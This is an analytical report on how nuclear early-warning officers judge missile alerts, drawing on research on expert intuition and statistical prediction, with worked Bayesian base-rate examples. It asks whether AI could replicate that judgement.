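# Human Intuition in Crisis Decisions: Whether AI Systems Can Replicate It, and What Is Lost When They Do Not

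## What a warning officer decides and what intuition means here

An early-warning system consists of the satellites, radars, computers and crews that detect missile launches and report them up the chain of command. The United States and the Soviet Union built theirs during the Cold War, and the United States and Russia still run the successors. An intercontinental missile takes about thirty minutes to reach its target, so a government that learns of the launch at once has time to get bombers off the ground or launch its own missiles before the incoming ones land. Because it would have to act before anything has been hit, somebody has to decide whether to believe the report.

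That work falls first to officers at consoles, who receive alerts. An alert is a system's report that an attack or other dangerous event may be under way. The data may be ambiguous, perhaps because only one kind of sensor has detected anything or because the number of missiles makes no military sense. The officer can pass the alert on as credible, hold it while checking, or call it false. A false alarm is an alert when there is no attack, and a miss is an attack that nobody recognises as one. An officer who grows more reluctant to pass alerts on will send up fewer false alarms but run a greater risk of a miss.

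According to *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026), semi-automated systems in the United States already detect and track possible launches, while human operators interpret the results. The Pentagon plans to use artificial intelligence to combine satellite, radar and intelligence data and find connections that analysts miss. How much of the interpretation a machine could take over depends on what that work involves, which is easiest to see by following an alert upwards.

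### From the sensor to the president

Infrared satellites detect the heat of a missile's rocket plume, and the system compares it with plumes from earlier launches. Minutes later, ground radars should detect the missile itself. US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), in their report *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, called this pairing a fundamental design feature because the two kinds of sensor respond to different physical effects and so provide a cross-check. The military term is "dual phenomenology". False detections are a persistent problem, the senators wrote, because other things in the atmosphere and on the ground give off similar infrared signals, and a detector sensitive enough to catch every launch will also catch many of those.

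US Strategic Command, which is responsible for American nuclear forces, defined the official terms for missile warning in a 2011 instruction. Hayes (2026) examined it in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 "Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations"*. Detection means picking out an event, such as a launch, from background noise like the aurora or solar glare. Discrimination means sorting events that threaten US interests from those that do not. Notification means sending the result to command centres. According to the instruction, operators can adjust the rate of anomalous reports but cannot bring it to zero.

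*The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) gives the most detailed public timetable for what follows. It assumes a Russian missile attack on the United States. In the table, NORAD is the joint US and Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America.

| Minutes after launch | What happens | What a person can still change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A satellite detects the plume and sends the data to the command centres | Nothing yet |
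| 4 | Crews at NORAD and Strategic Command report no, medium or high confidence in the threat | A rating of "no" keeps the alert from going to the President |
| 4 to 10 | Staff reach the President and any available advisers; the head of Strategic Command presents the threat and the options | The commander chooses what to recommend |
| 10 to 15 | Radars detect the missiles in mid-flight; computers update the likely targets | Crews confirm the attack, or find nothing to confirm |
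| 10 to 17 | The President deliberates | The President can decline to respond |
| 17 to 22 | The order goes out and launch crews authenticate it | Very little |
| 27 to 30 | The first warheads explode | |

The crews have about three minutes after the satellite's detection to give their confidence rating. The radar evidence, the other half of the cross-check, may not arrive until after the President's briefing has begun. Missiles from submarines close to the coast would leave even less time.

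Most alerts never reach the president. When sensors detect something, the command posts open a conference call. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch* describes how NORAD's command director contacts sensor sites around the world while the Pentagon sets up the call, then tells everyone on it whether the launch threatens North America. Hart and Goldwater counted 1,544 routine calls in 1979, and another 78 to evaluate possible threats. The next level up, a threat assessment conference, brings in senior officials such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Four took place in 1979 and the first half of 1980, caused by a spent rocket body falling out of orbit, simulated data mistakenly fed into the live computer, a Soviet training launch with an unusual trajectory, and a bad computer chip. The top-level conference, which includes the President, had never met.

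Those counts are more than forty years old, and Hayes found no public equivalent for the present. A quiet shift at the main US satellite-warning base now handles between six and twenty missiles. During recent wars, the base has handled hundreds in a day.

The Soviet Union used a different procedure, which Podvig (2025) reconstructs in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*. The warning system itself graded each alarm as a single target, a group of targets or a massive launch. One or two command centres may have had to evaluate an alarm before it reached the General Staff, whose duty officer would then set up a call among the political and military leaders. If they agreed, they could issue a preliminary command, which unlocked the communication channels for a launch order but did not launch any weapons. The General Staff would then wait for confirmation, normally the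 detection of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. Podvig thinks Russia probably still uses the same basic procedure, although its published doctrine now also mentions using nuclear weapons on reliable warning data alone.

### Who may say no

An officer can be part of this chain without having discretion, meaning the authority to withhold, delay or contradict an alert. American crews have discretion through the confidence rating, because a "no" from them stops the process. Unal, Cournoyer and colleagues (2022) write more generally in *Uncertainty and complexity in nuclear decision-making* that officers who read the data can escalate or calm a situation by what they report. Podvig raises the possibility that the most serious Soviet alarms, those for massive launches, went to the General Staff automatically and the lower centres sent their evaluation afterwards. If so, an officer at a lower centre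 could contradict such an alert but not hold it back.

The false alarm of June 1980 shows how easy it is to miss the distinction. A faulty chip put random missile counts on the displays at Strategic Air Command, which ran the US bomber force, and within about two minutes the duty controller there had sent crews to their aircraft to start the engines. Podvig's earlier paper, *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), treats the order as the controller's own discretion, because no conference had to approve it. But according to Hart and Goldwater, standing instructions told the controller to alert the bombers on any indication of attack, which left almost no authority to wait. The command did not tell its duty officers to compare the direct sensor data with NORAD's figures first until after the incident.

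The senators were satisfied with the people involved, who said in interviews that every command post had concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. The 2023 account is harsher, and its timeline, in which the alert lasted 33 minutes, supports the criticism. Operators kept working through their procedures even though their sensor displays showed no missiles. The account suggests that the checklist might have helped if it had included an entry like "I don't trust this thing". People reached the right judgement quickly but had no approved way to act on it. Hart and Goldwater themselves asked, but did not answer, whether any checklist could cover every scenario and whether training taught controllers to balance the checklist with sound judgement.

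Official definitions also influence the officer's decisions. In theatre warning, which serves forces in a particular region, Strategic Command's instruction defines a "false report" as one that did not meet the criteria for release or described an event that did not occur. The operator cancels it and tells the other stations. Failing to release a report of a real event that met the criteria is called a "mission failure". Theatre commanders have openly chosen speed over certainty because short-range missiles arrive so quickly, and they accept more false reports as a result. In peacetime an operator must take two separate actions to send a warning message, but in a crisis the site commander may reduce that to one.

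(A "false report" in this sense is narrower than a false alarm. The Soviet training launch of 1980 was perfectly real, so a report of it would have been correct. It would have become a false alarm if somebody had taken it for an attack.)

An officer who is free to judge an alert may also choose to pass it up the chain of command. In 1995, Russian radar operators picked up an unidentified missile that was actually a Norwegian research rocket, and a duty general decided to send the alert to the highest levels, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Strategic Command and Control*.

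### Intuition as recognition

People often say that an officer draws on intuition in those three minutes, but they use the word in several senses. In War Room's *Meat Versus Machines*, Andrew Hill and Stephen Gerras of the US Army War College distinguish three: spiritual access to truth, gut reactions inherited from evolution, and the trained eye of the expert. Only the expert kind is relevant here, because the spiritual kind can't be tested and evolution did not prepare people to interpret infrared satellite data.

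The standard account of expert intuition comes from Herbert Simon, a decision theorist and one of the founders of artificial intelligence, who defined intuition as the recognition of patterns stored in memory. A cue in the situation brings up something the expert has learned, and the answer arrives without any reasoning that the expert could report. In the same way, people recognise a friend's face at once but would struggle to describe it well enough for a stranger to pick it out. Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, trace the idea to research on chess, which estimated that a master has 50,000 to 100,000 patterns in memory and so can find a good move without calculating every line.

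Much of this is tacit knowledge, skill that a person can use but cannot fully put into words. Kahneman and Klein's best example is nurses in intensive care for newborns, who could tell that an infant was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it. At first, the nurses could not explain how they knew. Researchers then went through specific cases with them and identified a set of cues. Some had not yet appeared in the medical or nursing literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

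Simon's account treats intuition as recognition, which he thought was straightforward to program as rules of the form "if this cue, then that response". His definition therefore doesn't reserve intuition for people. It also makes intuition only as good as the experience behind it. Kahneman and Klein trust an expert's intuition when the environment is regular enough to predict and the expert has had a proper chance to learn its regularities, and they warn that feeling sure is no evidence of being right. Warning crews get a lot of practice with test launches, glare and satellites, but nobody on any crew has ever seen a large nuclear attack. They can become experts in what is harmless, while their idea of what an attack looks like comes from exercises and theory.

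### Four parts of the judgement

Recognition in Simon's sense covers only some of what the officer does. It helps to divide the judgement into four parts.

- *Cue recognition* is seeing at once what a pattern of sensor data resembles. An operator looks at a bright infrared source and takes it for sunlight, because a rising missile does not behave like that.
- *Context* is knowledge from outside the sensor about how likely an attack is and what one would look like. An officer who knows that a foreign navy is holding an exercise reads a launch from its waters differently.
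- *Instrument doubt* is the suspicion that the warning system itself is at fault. In June 1980 different command posts were receiving quite different missile counts, which a real attack could not explain.
- *Restraint* is unwillingness to set off a catastrophe on uncertain evidence. Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who reported a satellite alarm as false in 1983, later said he had thought the odds were even.

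This division is an aid to analysis, not an established theory, and no experiment has shown that the mind keeps the four parts separate. Unal and colleagues note that the nuclear literature has not yet studied in detail what intuition contributes to these decisions, so no accepted scheme exists. In practice the parts overlap. The crews of 1980 gave three reasons for disbelieving the warning: the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers on the display followed no sequence that a missile launch would produce, and the command posts disagreed with each other. Noticing the odd sequence is cue recognition, but it also requires some context, because one has to know how an attack would unfold. The other two reasons are instrument doubt.

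This report separates them because they draw on different information, and a machine might do well at one and badly at another. Agahi, for instance, expects AI to be good at detecting launches (cue recognition) and possibly at spotting faulty sensors from unusual patterns in their readings (instrument doubt). She is more doubtful that it can judge whether a launch is a real threat (context), because that depends on political and military circumstances the system may have no information about. Restraint differs from the rest because it governs how sure a person has to be before acting on an estimate of what is happening, and does not make the estimate more accurate.

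### Three questions that get run together

The question "Could a machine replace the officer?" contains at least three questions, and people often use evidence on one to answer another.

One question is about accuracy, and asks whether a machine given the same alerts would tell attacks from false alarms as well as a trained crew does. Measurement could answer this, at least in principle, and Hill and Gerras are right to insist on it in their War Room essay. They argue that people have been treating the superiority of human intuition as a settled belief when it is a hypothesis, and that simple statistical formulas have matched or beaten expert judgement in many fields. But they are arguing for testing, and they allow that expert intuition may yet turn out to be a real human advantage. Nuclear attack is also hard to test, because there have been no true alarms to score anyone on.

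Another dispute is about whether a machine can weigh stakes. Suppose a system reports a 30 per cent chance of attack and the figure is exactly right. Somebody still has to decide what action that figure justifies, which depends on how bad it would be to act on a false alarm or miss a real attack. A designer can write that decision into the software in advance. An accuracy score can't settle whether the machine then weighs the stakes itself or only applies a judgement that a person made years earlier in a calm office.

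The remaining question is whether people want a human there for reasons other than accuracy. *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) describes an "always/never" requirement for American nuclear forces: the weapons must always be available when the President orders their use, and must never launch or detonate by accident or without the President's authority. Better sensors and software can help prevent accidents, but the requirement for presidential authority concerns who has the right to decide. A machine that launched a weapon on its own would violate that requirement even if it made no errors.

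It is rarely clear from public statements which of the three is meant. When Antony Blinken, as US Secretary of State, said that AI should not be making the decisions about when to use a nuclear weapon, he could have meant that it would get them wrong, that it could not understand what was at stake, or that such a decision belongs to an accountable person however good the software becomes. Hill and Gerras hold that US policies that keep a human in the loop rest on a belief in the power of human intuition. If they are right, a good enough test result for an AI system would undermine those policies, but it would not if the policies rest on authority instead.

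## Can tacit skill be copied? Philosophical arguments and studies of experts

According to an old philosophical argument, nobody can build a machine that judges alerts as well as a crew does, because the crew's skill is tacit.

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, summed up the argument in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) when he wrote that we can know more than we can tell. One of his examples was cycling. A cyclist who starts to fall to one side steers into the fall, and a formula from physics gives how sharply to turn at a given speed and lean. Hardly any cyclist knows the formula, and learning it wouldn't help anyone stay on a bicycle. Knowledge that experts can't put into words was a practical problem for early artificial intelligence, because programmers often worked by asking experts for their rules and writing those rules into software.

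### The argument that experts follow no rules

Polanyi thought that the cyclist follows rules without knowing them. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher, and his brother Stuart, an operations researcher, doubted that the cyclist follows rules at all. They developed their view in research funded by the US Air Force on how pilots acquire skill and handle emergencies.

Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1980), in *A Five-Stage Model of the Mental Activities Involved in Directed Skill Acquisition*, describe how a student progresses from novice to master. A novice pilot applies memorised rules to features anyone could identify, such as an instrument reading. A competent pilot also recognises what they call aspects, such as the aircraft being close to stalling. Instructors can teach aspects only by pointing out good examples. A proficient pilot sees the whole situation in terms of a goal. During a landing, the pilot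 notices the aircraft's position and hardly notices the ground beyond the runway, but still uses a maxim to choose what to do. An expert has met so many situations that each one immediately prompts a response. A master has the same abilities as an expert, but is at times so absorbed that he stops monitoring his performance. Pilots reported that experts fly worse when they suddenly start to reflect on what they are doing.

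On this account, only beginners rely on rules, so a programmer who presses an expert for rules will get the ones the expert learned as a novice and no longer uses.

Dreyfus and Dreyfus rely mostly on descriptions, taken from pilots, instruction manuals, studies of chess players and a musician's account of learning jazz. They also cite a laboratory puzzle in which people had to decide which cards or envelopes to turn over to find out whether a rule had been broken. When the rule concerned sealed letters and the stamps they needed, 22 of 24 people chose correctly. When the same logical rule used arbitrary symbols, only seven did. This shows that people reason much better about familiar things, but not that their brains contain no rules. Dreyfus and Dreyfus concede that no argument in principle excludes stored rules, and say only that there is "not a shred of experimental evidence" for them.

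### What learning from examples changes

Experts and programmers no longer have to state the rules. A learning system takes a large set of past cases labeled with the right answers and adjusts its internal numbers until its outputs match those answers. The Dreyfus account even seems to support this approach, because it traces skill to concrete cases and says that pupils learn aspects from examples. The Dreyfus argument counts against copying an expert through stated rules, but it leaves other ways open.

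Part of the objection still holds, first for skills that depend on the body. During a fire at a plastics factory, a commander felt that the roof under him was spongy, concluded that the fire was below, and ordered his crew off. Any roof can feel spongy to an inexperienced firefighter, and nobody can describe the difference. A machine cannot learn from a cue that no sensor records. In their War Room essay, Hill and Gerras answer that people who demand human-like processes from a machine are confusing ways with ends. A machine doesn't need to feel the roof if a heat sensor can find the same fire. They are largely right about missile warning, since most of the officer's evidence already arrives through a screen. The exceptions include hearing uncertainty in someone's voice during a phone call to a radar site.

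High stakes are harder to reproduce. Dreyfus and Dreyfus mention research on judges who followed the published guidelines in an experiment but relied heavily on what attorneys and probation officers recommended in their own courtrooms. A machine trained on exercises would likewise learn how officers behave in exercises, where nobody dies if an officer believes a false alarm. Restraint is the part of their judgement that this data would be most likely to misrepresent.

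Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1979), who champion intuition, accept in *The Psychic Boom* that it has limits. An expert can get locked into a wrong reading of a situation and go on acting on it "blindly, albeit brilliantly". A pilot can sometimes escape by attending to details that the current reading treats as unimportant, much as a line drawing of a cube seems to flip when the viewer deliberately looks at a different corner. If no past situation fits, intuition fails, and the pilot has to work out an answer from general knowledge. Their example is Harvey Gibson, an airline pilot who lowered the landing gear to slow a Boeing 727 that was diving at close to the speed of sound.

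### How fire commanders decide

The psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues studied what experts do under pressure by interviewing 26 fire officers, who had 23 years of experience on average, about difficult incidents they had handled (Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1988, *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*). Of the 156 decisions covered, 132 had taken less than a minute. In more than 80 per cent of the decisions, the officer had recognised the situation as a familiar type and done what one typically does about it. The researchers had expected the officers to compare options, but found signs of this in fewer than 12 per cent. Many officers didn't think they had made a decision, so the interviewers had to ask what a foolish novice might have done instead.

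Klein (1997), in *Making Decisions in Natural Environments*, sets out the resulting theory, the recognition-primed decision model. It works like this:

1. The commander recognises the type of situation. With that comes a sense of which cues matter, what should happen next, which goals are reasonable and what the typical response is.
2. If the situation is unclear, or something unexpected happens, the commander tries to build a story that explains the evidence. Where two stories compete, the commander prefers the more consistent and plausible one.
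3. The commander imagines carrying out the typical response in this particular place. Klein calls this mental simulation.
4. If the response works in imagination, the commander orders it. If it has a flaw, the commander tries to repair it, and otherwise drops it and tests the next most typical response.

In the simplest and probably most common case, the commander goes straight from recognition to action. Whether or not the case is this simple, the commander aims to find the first option that works rather than the best one.

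One rescue shows both the speed of the method and its limits. A woman was hanging, semi-conscious and face down, from the supports of a sign on a highway overpass. The commander thought of the standard harness, imagined turning her over to fasten it, and rejected it as too dangerous. A rescue strap had the same drawback. He then thought of the belt that firefighters use to clip themselves to ladders, which fastens from behind. He imagined using it, then ordered it. The whole decision took less than a minute, but he had not accounted for the woman's build. The belt was designed for a sturdy firefighter in a thick coat, and she slipped through it, luckily into the arms of a crew on a ladder below. The commander realised only afterwards that a plain rope would have worked.

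Klein and colleagues did not study whether the decisions were correct, and they relied on the officers' memories. A later chess experiment, which Klein reports, comes closer to measuring the quality of decisions. Sixteen skilled players each said aloud the first move they thought of in each of four difficult positions. Grandmasters had judged about one in six of the legal moves to be acceptable. Nearly two thirds of the players' first moves (41 of 64) were acceptable, so fast recognition is a real skill, although it often produced bad moves.

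A warning officer spends more effort working out what is happening than choosing a response, so the second step of the model matters most. In one of the fire cases, a firefighter led his crew into a burning house and sprayed water on what seemed to be the source of the fire. The water had less effect than it should have, and the house was growing very hot and oddly quiet. He had no idea why, but he ordered everyone out, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The fire had been in the basement. He attributed his decision to a "sixth sense". Klein and colleagues think he noticed a mismatch between the heat, the noise and the effect of the water, which normally go together.

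The crews who disbelieved the false alarm of June 1980 did something similar when they saw missile counts that followed no plausible sequence. They didn't need to have seen a real attack to know that something was wrong. But a mismatch shows only that people's expectations have failed, and a real attack that began in a way nobody had planned for would also look wrong.

Recognition also became less useful when a fire was unlike anything the officers had seen. One fire in the study, at an oil pumping station, burned for almost a week and was far beyond the experience of the local firefighters. More than half of the decisions there came from conscious deliberation, nearly always in a group, and the commander eventually brought in consultants. Some decisions took several hours. A warning crew facing an unprecedented alert may need the same kind of discussion but has about three minutes for it.

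### Recovering the nurses' cues

The study of nurses in intensive care for newborns is the best evidence that tacit knowledge can be made explicit. Kahneman and Klein report that interviewers recovered the cues nurses used to recognise the early signs of infection. Researchers then confirmed the findings with nurses at a different hospital and wrote a training programme that taught these signs to new staff.

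*A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses Patient Assessment Skills* (Miletello, 1995) suggests why the nurses had found their knowledge so hard to explain. One condition expert nurses watch for is NEC, a bowel disease in newborns that can appear in several ways. Each of its early signs is a small change that most infants will probably show at some point during their stay, so no single sign means much. The nurses follow these changes over time and look for clusters. The teaching literature gave beginners little help with this.

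A learning system is also well suited to finding a pattern of that kind, in which many weak signs matter only in combination. But the interviewers could ask the nurses about cases in which they had been right, because blood tests eventually showed which infants had an infection. Researchers could interview warning officers in the same way about false alarms and recover the cues that made them doubtful, but they could not ask anyone how an actual nuclear attack looked in its first minute.

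### Formulas that beat the experts

Klein's field took shape as a movement after 1988, when the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. It treats the best practitioners as the standard for everyone else. When other psychologists checked experts' judgments against what later happened, the experts looked much less skilled.

The psychologist Paul Meehl began this work in 1954 by reviewing about 20 studies that compared predictions by people, mostly clinical psychologists, with predictions by simple statistical formulas. The outcomes included college success and reoffending. According to Kahneman and Klein, the formulas were more accurate in almost every case, even though they used only part of the information the clinicians had. A later review covered 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine. Formulas were more accurate in 63, clinicians were more accurate in 8, and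 65 showed no difference. *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005), an assessment of Meehl's contribution, concludes that his original finding has held up extremely well.

Meehl's formulas came from data on outcomes. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, tried something closer to copying. He took the personality-test profiles of 861 psychiatric patients already diagnosed with either psychosis or neurosis. Each of 29 clinical psychologists had rated every profile for how psychotic it looked. For each psychologist, Goldberg calculated the weighted sum of the 11 test scores that best reproduced that person's ratings. He built these models from the ratings alone, without using the patients' diagnoses.

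Goldberg then compared the ratings with the diagnoses. The figures are correlations, where 0 means no relation to the truth and 1 means a perfect match.

| Source of the rating | Correlation with the true diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Best weighted sum, fitted to the diagnoses themselves | 0.46 |
| Most accurate model of a psychologist | 0.43 |
| Most accurate psychologist | 0.39 |
| Average of all 29 psychologists' ratings | 0.35 |
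| Typical model of a psychologist | 0.31 |
| Typical psychologist | 0.28 |

The typical model did slightly better than the typical psychologist it imitated. The result also held when Goldberg built the models from a small set of patients and tested them on new ones.

It seems odd that a copy could be better than the original. The explanation is noise. A psychologist who is tired or distracted may rate the same profile differently on different days, and this random variation can only make the ratings less accurate. The model applies the psychologist's usual weights every time. Goldberg used an equation that separates the gain from the loss:

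$$r_{\text{judge}} = G R_e R_s + C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}$$

Here $r_{\text{judge}}$ is the psychologist's accuracy. $R_e$ is how well the best weighted sum of the scores predicts the diagnosis, and $G$ is how closely the psychologist's weights agree with the best ones. $R_s$ is how well a weighted sum reproduces the psychologist's own ratings. Whatever it fails to reproduce may be noise or a real insight into combinations of scores that a weighted sum can't express. $C$ measures how closely that remainder tracks the truth.

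The model's accuracy is $G R_e$, because it follows its own weights perfectly. With Goldberg's averages, that is 0.68 × 0.46, or 0.31. For the psychologist, inconsistency multiplies this by 0.77, giving 0.24. The second term adds about 0.05 for insight that the model did not capture, bringing the total close to the measured 0.28. So the model did lose some expertise, but it was still more accurate than the psychologists because their inconsistency had lowered their accuracy by slightly more than this insight had raised it.

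A more flexible learning system might capture some of that missing insight as well. But averaging several people's judgments also removes noise, and it doesn't require a machine. The average of all 29 psychologists' judgments scored 0.35, better than the typical model, and a model of that average did slightly worse than the average itself. A conference call between command posts could have some of the same benefit, provided the participants judge independently and don't all depend on one faulty feed.

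We can learn little about restraint from Goldberg's result. The psychologists had to spread their ratings over a fixed scale, and his measure of accuracy deliberately ignored how common each of them thought psychosis was. The models therefore copied how the psychologists ranked the cases, but not the threshold at which they would act.

### When intuition deserves trust

Daniel Kahneman, who had spent much of his career documenting errors of intuition, worked for several years with Klein, who had long admired experts, to find out why their evidence led to opposite conclusions. They concluded that they had been studying different kinds of work. Skilled intuition requires a regular environment with valid cues, meaning stable relationships between what a person can observe and what happens next. It also requires a proper chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

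A commander who has attended hundreds of fires has had time to learn the signs that a burning building is about to collapse. Practice can't make a stock-picker's hunches trustworthy, because publicly available information about a company gives almost no sign of how its shares will do. Feedback can also mislead. An early twentieth-century physician often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid, and checked by feeling the patient's tongue. He was usually right because he spread the disease himself by not washing his hands between patients. Kahneman and Klein borrow the term "wicked" for environments like this one, where people learn the wrong lesson from experience.

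They expect algorithms to do better than people in two settings. Where cues are weak, statistics can reveal regularities that people miss, and a formula will apply them consistently, though its predictions may still be wrong much of the time. Where cues are almost perfect, as they are for automatic airport trains, algorithms do better because people's attention lapses. In other settings, people with enough practice usually find the good cues themselves. An algorithm also needs, among other things, a reliable measure of the right answer, a body of similar cases, and conditions stable enough that it won't become obsolete. Lending meets these requirements. Few borrowers default, but banks have records of many who did, and algorithms have largely replaced loan officers.

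Missile warning satisfies the conditions for recognising cues but not for judging context. Rocket plumes obey physics, launches are frequent, and later radar tracks can show whether the crew read the plume correctly, so officers should become good at recognising cues. Kahneman and Klein discuss a survey that found real expertise among photo interpreters and poor performance among intelligence analysts. A warning officer's task of identifying a plume resembles interpreting a photograph, but judging whether a foreign government would attack tonight is intelligence analysis. Kahneman and Klein warn that people who are good at one part of their work tend to feel just as confident about the parts where they have no skill.

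Doubting an instrument probably falls in between. Equipment fails, and crews usually learn afterwards what went wrong. But engineers then repair the fault, so the next failure is likely to be new.

Officers who judge whether a nuclear attack is under way have never had feedback from a real one. Every nuclear alert so far has been false, so an officer who dismissed each one without looking at the screen would have a perfect record. We therefore can't tell from such a record whether an officer is skilled or just habitually disbelieves alerts. We can't tell from a single famous success either, especially if the officer thought a real attack was as likely as a false alarm.

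A learning system would have the same problem more severely. Training reduces a system's errors on past cases. If every past nuclear alert is labeled "false", the system can reach zero errors by answering "false" every time. Its designers would have to add invented attacks, drawn from simulations, exercises and theories of what an enemy might do. Officers get their idea of an attack from the same sources. The machine would have a real advantage, because it could train on millions of these invented attacks and its performance wouldn't vary from day to day. But if the planners are wrong about how a war would start, both the machine and the officer will be wrong too.

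Goldberg's method copies the expert, so it needs no outcomes. A model of the officers would be more consistent than they are, but it would also copy any false beliefs they have about attacks. Goldberg checked his models against real diagnoses, but nobody could find these errors by checking the model against real attacks.

All of this applies less strongly to theatre warning, because recent wars have given both people and machines plenty of real missiles to learn from.

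### Whether people have an advantage in war

Hill and Gerras use much of this research to question the human officer's advantage over machines. They write in War Room that the brain is "made of meat" and that there is no reason to think it has advantages technology could never match. Meehl's formulas did better than people in complex and uncertain situations, which is where people claim to be at their best. War also seldom offers stable patterns, repeated practice or clear feedback. People who make bad calls in war tend to die before they can learn from them, whereas a machine can survive its mistakes.

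They are right that nobody has shown an inherent human advantage. The Dreyfus brothers came closest to arguing for one, and even they admitted they had no proof. The rest of the case is weaker, at least for nuclear warning.

Complexity alone does not explain why the formulas won. Meehl's formulas were based on records of known outcomes, and Goldberg's models were based on experts whose ratings already bore some relation to the truth. Without either, a formula has no consistent signal to use. Unlike Hill and Gerras, Kahneman and Klein group war with poker, as an activity where much is uncertain but good moves reliably improve the odds. If they are right, soldiers can acquire real intuition with enough practice, and the main obstacle is a shortage of practice, which affects machines as well.

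Hill and Gerras respond in War Room that the machine's supposed need for large datasets is out of date, because newer systems can handle a task after seeing a few examples of it, or none. That is true, and it removes what used to be a human advantage. These systems apply what they learned from other material, much as an officer who has never seen an attack draws on having studied how one might unfold. The newer methods therefore put the machine on a level with the officer, but they don't supply the missing evidence about attacks.

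The argument that machines can survive their mistakes is even weaker. If a machine mistakes a false alarm for a nuclear attack, the resulting war may kill everyone who could retrain it. The machine can make that mistake safely in a simulation and try again, but so can a human officer.

Engineers could do part of the testing that Hill and Gerras call for by replaying old false alarms and checking whether a machine rejects them as reliably as the crews did. These replays would not show whether the machine or the crews would recognise a real attack.

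## The arithmetic of a rare alarm

A detector that rarely makes mistakes can still produce alerts that are nearly always false. This happens whenever attacks are much rarer than the detector's mistakes, whether the detector is an officer or a machine.

### What an alert is worth

Bayes' rule is the formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. It is easiest to use with odds. If the odds of an attack are 1 to 4, there is one chance of an attack for every four chances of none, so the probability is 20 per cent. The rule is then a single multiplication:

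$$\text{odds after the evidence} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{attack})}{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{no attack})}$$

The fraction is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the attack is real than if it is not. The odds before the evidence come from the base rate, which is how often attacks happen.

Here is an example with invented numbers. A detector watches for missiles in ten-minute windows. It catches 99 per cent of attacks and raises a false alarm in 1 of every 10,000 windows that contain no attack. The likelihood ratio of an alert is therefore 0.99 divided by 0.0001, or 9,900.

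Suppose there is one attack per million windows in calm times. Multiplying those odds by 9,900 gives about 1 to 100, so an alert means roughly a 1 per cent chance of attack. Counting cases gives the same answer, because a million windows, or 19 years, would contain on average one attack and a hundred false alarms. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) calls this the base-rate trap and describes it in systems that flag suspicious people, most of whom are innocent. Stricter criteria reduce the false alarms, but beyond a certain point they also make the system miss real targets.

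Now suppose a crisis raises the base rate to one in a thousand windows. The same alert from the same detector now means a 91 per cent chance of attack. The difference comes entirely from context the officer had before looking at the screen.

One in a thousand is an extreme figure. If it held for a week, an attack during that week would be more likely than not. Nobody can measure the true figure, and *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack*, a Stanford paper on warning systems, cautions that such probabilities may be fuzzy because so little evidence supports them. If the base rate in a crisis could be anywhere from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, the chance of attack after an alert could be anywhere from 50 to 99 per cent. The false-alarm rate may also change, because militaries hold more exercises and crews take less time to check. If it rose tenfold, the 91 per cent chance of attack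 would fall to about 50 per cent.

The hypothetical detector would raise about five false alarms a year. For comparison, *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) uses public American counts for 1977 to 1983, when conferences to evaluate a possible threat took place between 43 and 255 times a year. Threat assessment conferences, the next level up, took place twice a year in three of those years and never in the other four.

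Details of the alert are evidence too. Suppose the display shows only five missiles, and that a fault is 50 times more likely than an attack to produce this display. Dividing the odds of an attack by 50 lowers its probability from 91 per cent to about 17 per cent. (Stanislav Petrov found an attack with only five missiles implausible in 1983, according to the German research institute bidt.) But the figure of 50 depends on a belief about how an enemy would start a war. An officer who thought a small first strike fairly plausible might use 5 instead, which would leave the probability of an attack at 66 per cent.

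### When silence is evidence

Detecting no missiles can be as informative as detecting them, provided the radar would have picked them up. Suppose a ground radar detects 95 per cent of attacks once the missiles are in view, and wrongly reports missiles on one occasion in a thousand. If it detects nothing when the missiles should be in view, the likelihood ratio is 0.05 divided by 0.999, or about one twentieth. This lowers the probability of an attack from 91 per cent to 33 per cent.

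This calculation applies only once the radar has had time to detect the missiles. In Blair's timetable, that happens ten to fifteen minutes after launch. At minute four the screen will be empty whether or not an attack is coming, so it should not reassure an officer. The likelihood ratio is 1, and the probability stays at 91 per cent.

The radar might also be broken, and if the chance of that is 10 per cent, its silence at minute fifteen lowers the 91 per cent only to 59 per cent. Doubting an instrument can therefore make an officer more worried or less worried, depending on the instrument.

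| Evidence | Chance of attack in calm times | Chance of attack in the crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite alert alone | 1% | 91% |
| Alert showing only five missiles | 0.02% | 17% |
| Alert, radar silent before missiles could be in view | 1% | 91% |
| Alert, radar silent when missiles should be in view | 0.05% | 33% |
| Alert, radar also detects missiles | 90% | 99.99% |

American naval intelligence misread a silence of this kind in 1941. It last intercepted radio signals from Japan's aircraft carriers on 26 November, eleven days before they attacked Pearl Harbor. Analysts reported "nothing to indicate Fleet out of home waters", and the Office of Naval Intelligence concluded that the carriers were still in port or nearby. In *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, Blum and Paté-Cornell (2018) use American military studies from 1941 to estimate how strong the silence was as evidence.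 They put the chance of hearing nothing at 80 per cent whether the carriers were in home waters or crossing the open Pacific. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, so the silence gave no reason to favour home waters over the open Pacific. It did count against places such as the Japanese-held islands of the central Pacific, where the Americans expected a lot of radio traffic. If both American listening stations had been out of order, the silence would have given no information about where the carriers were.

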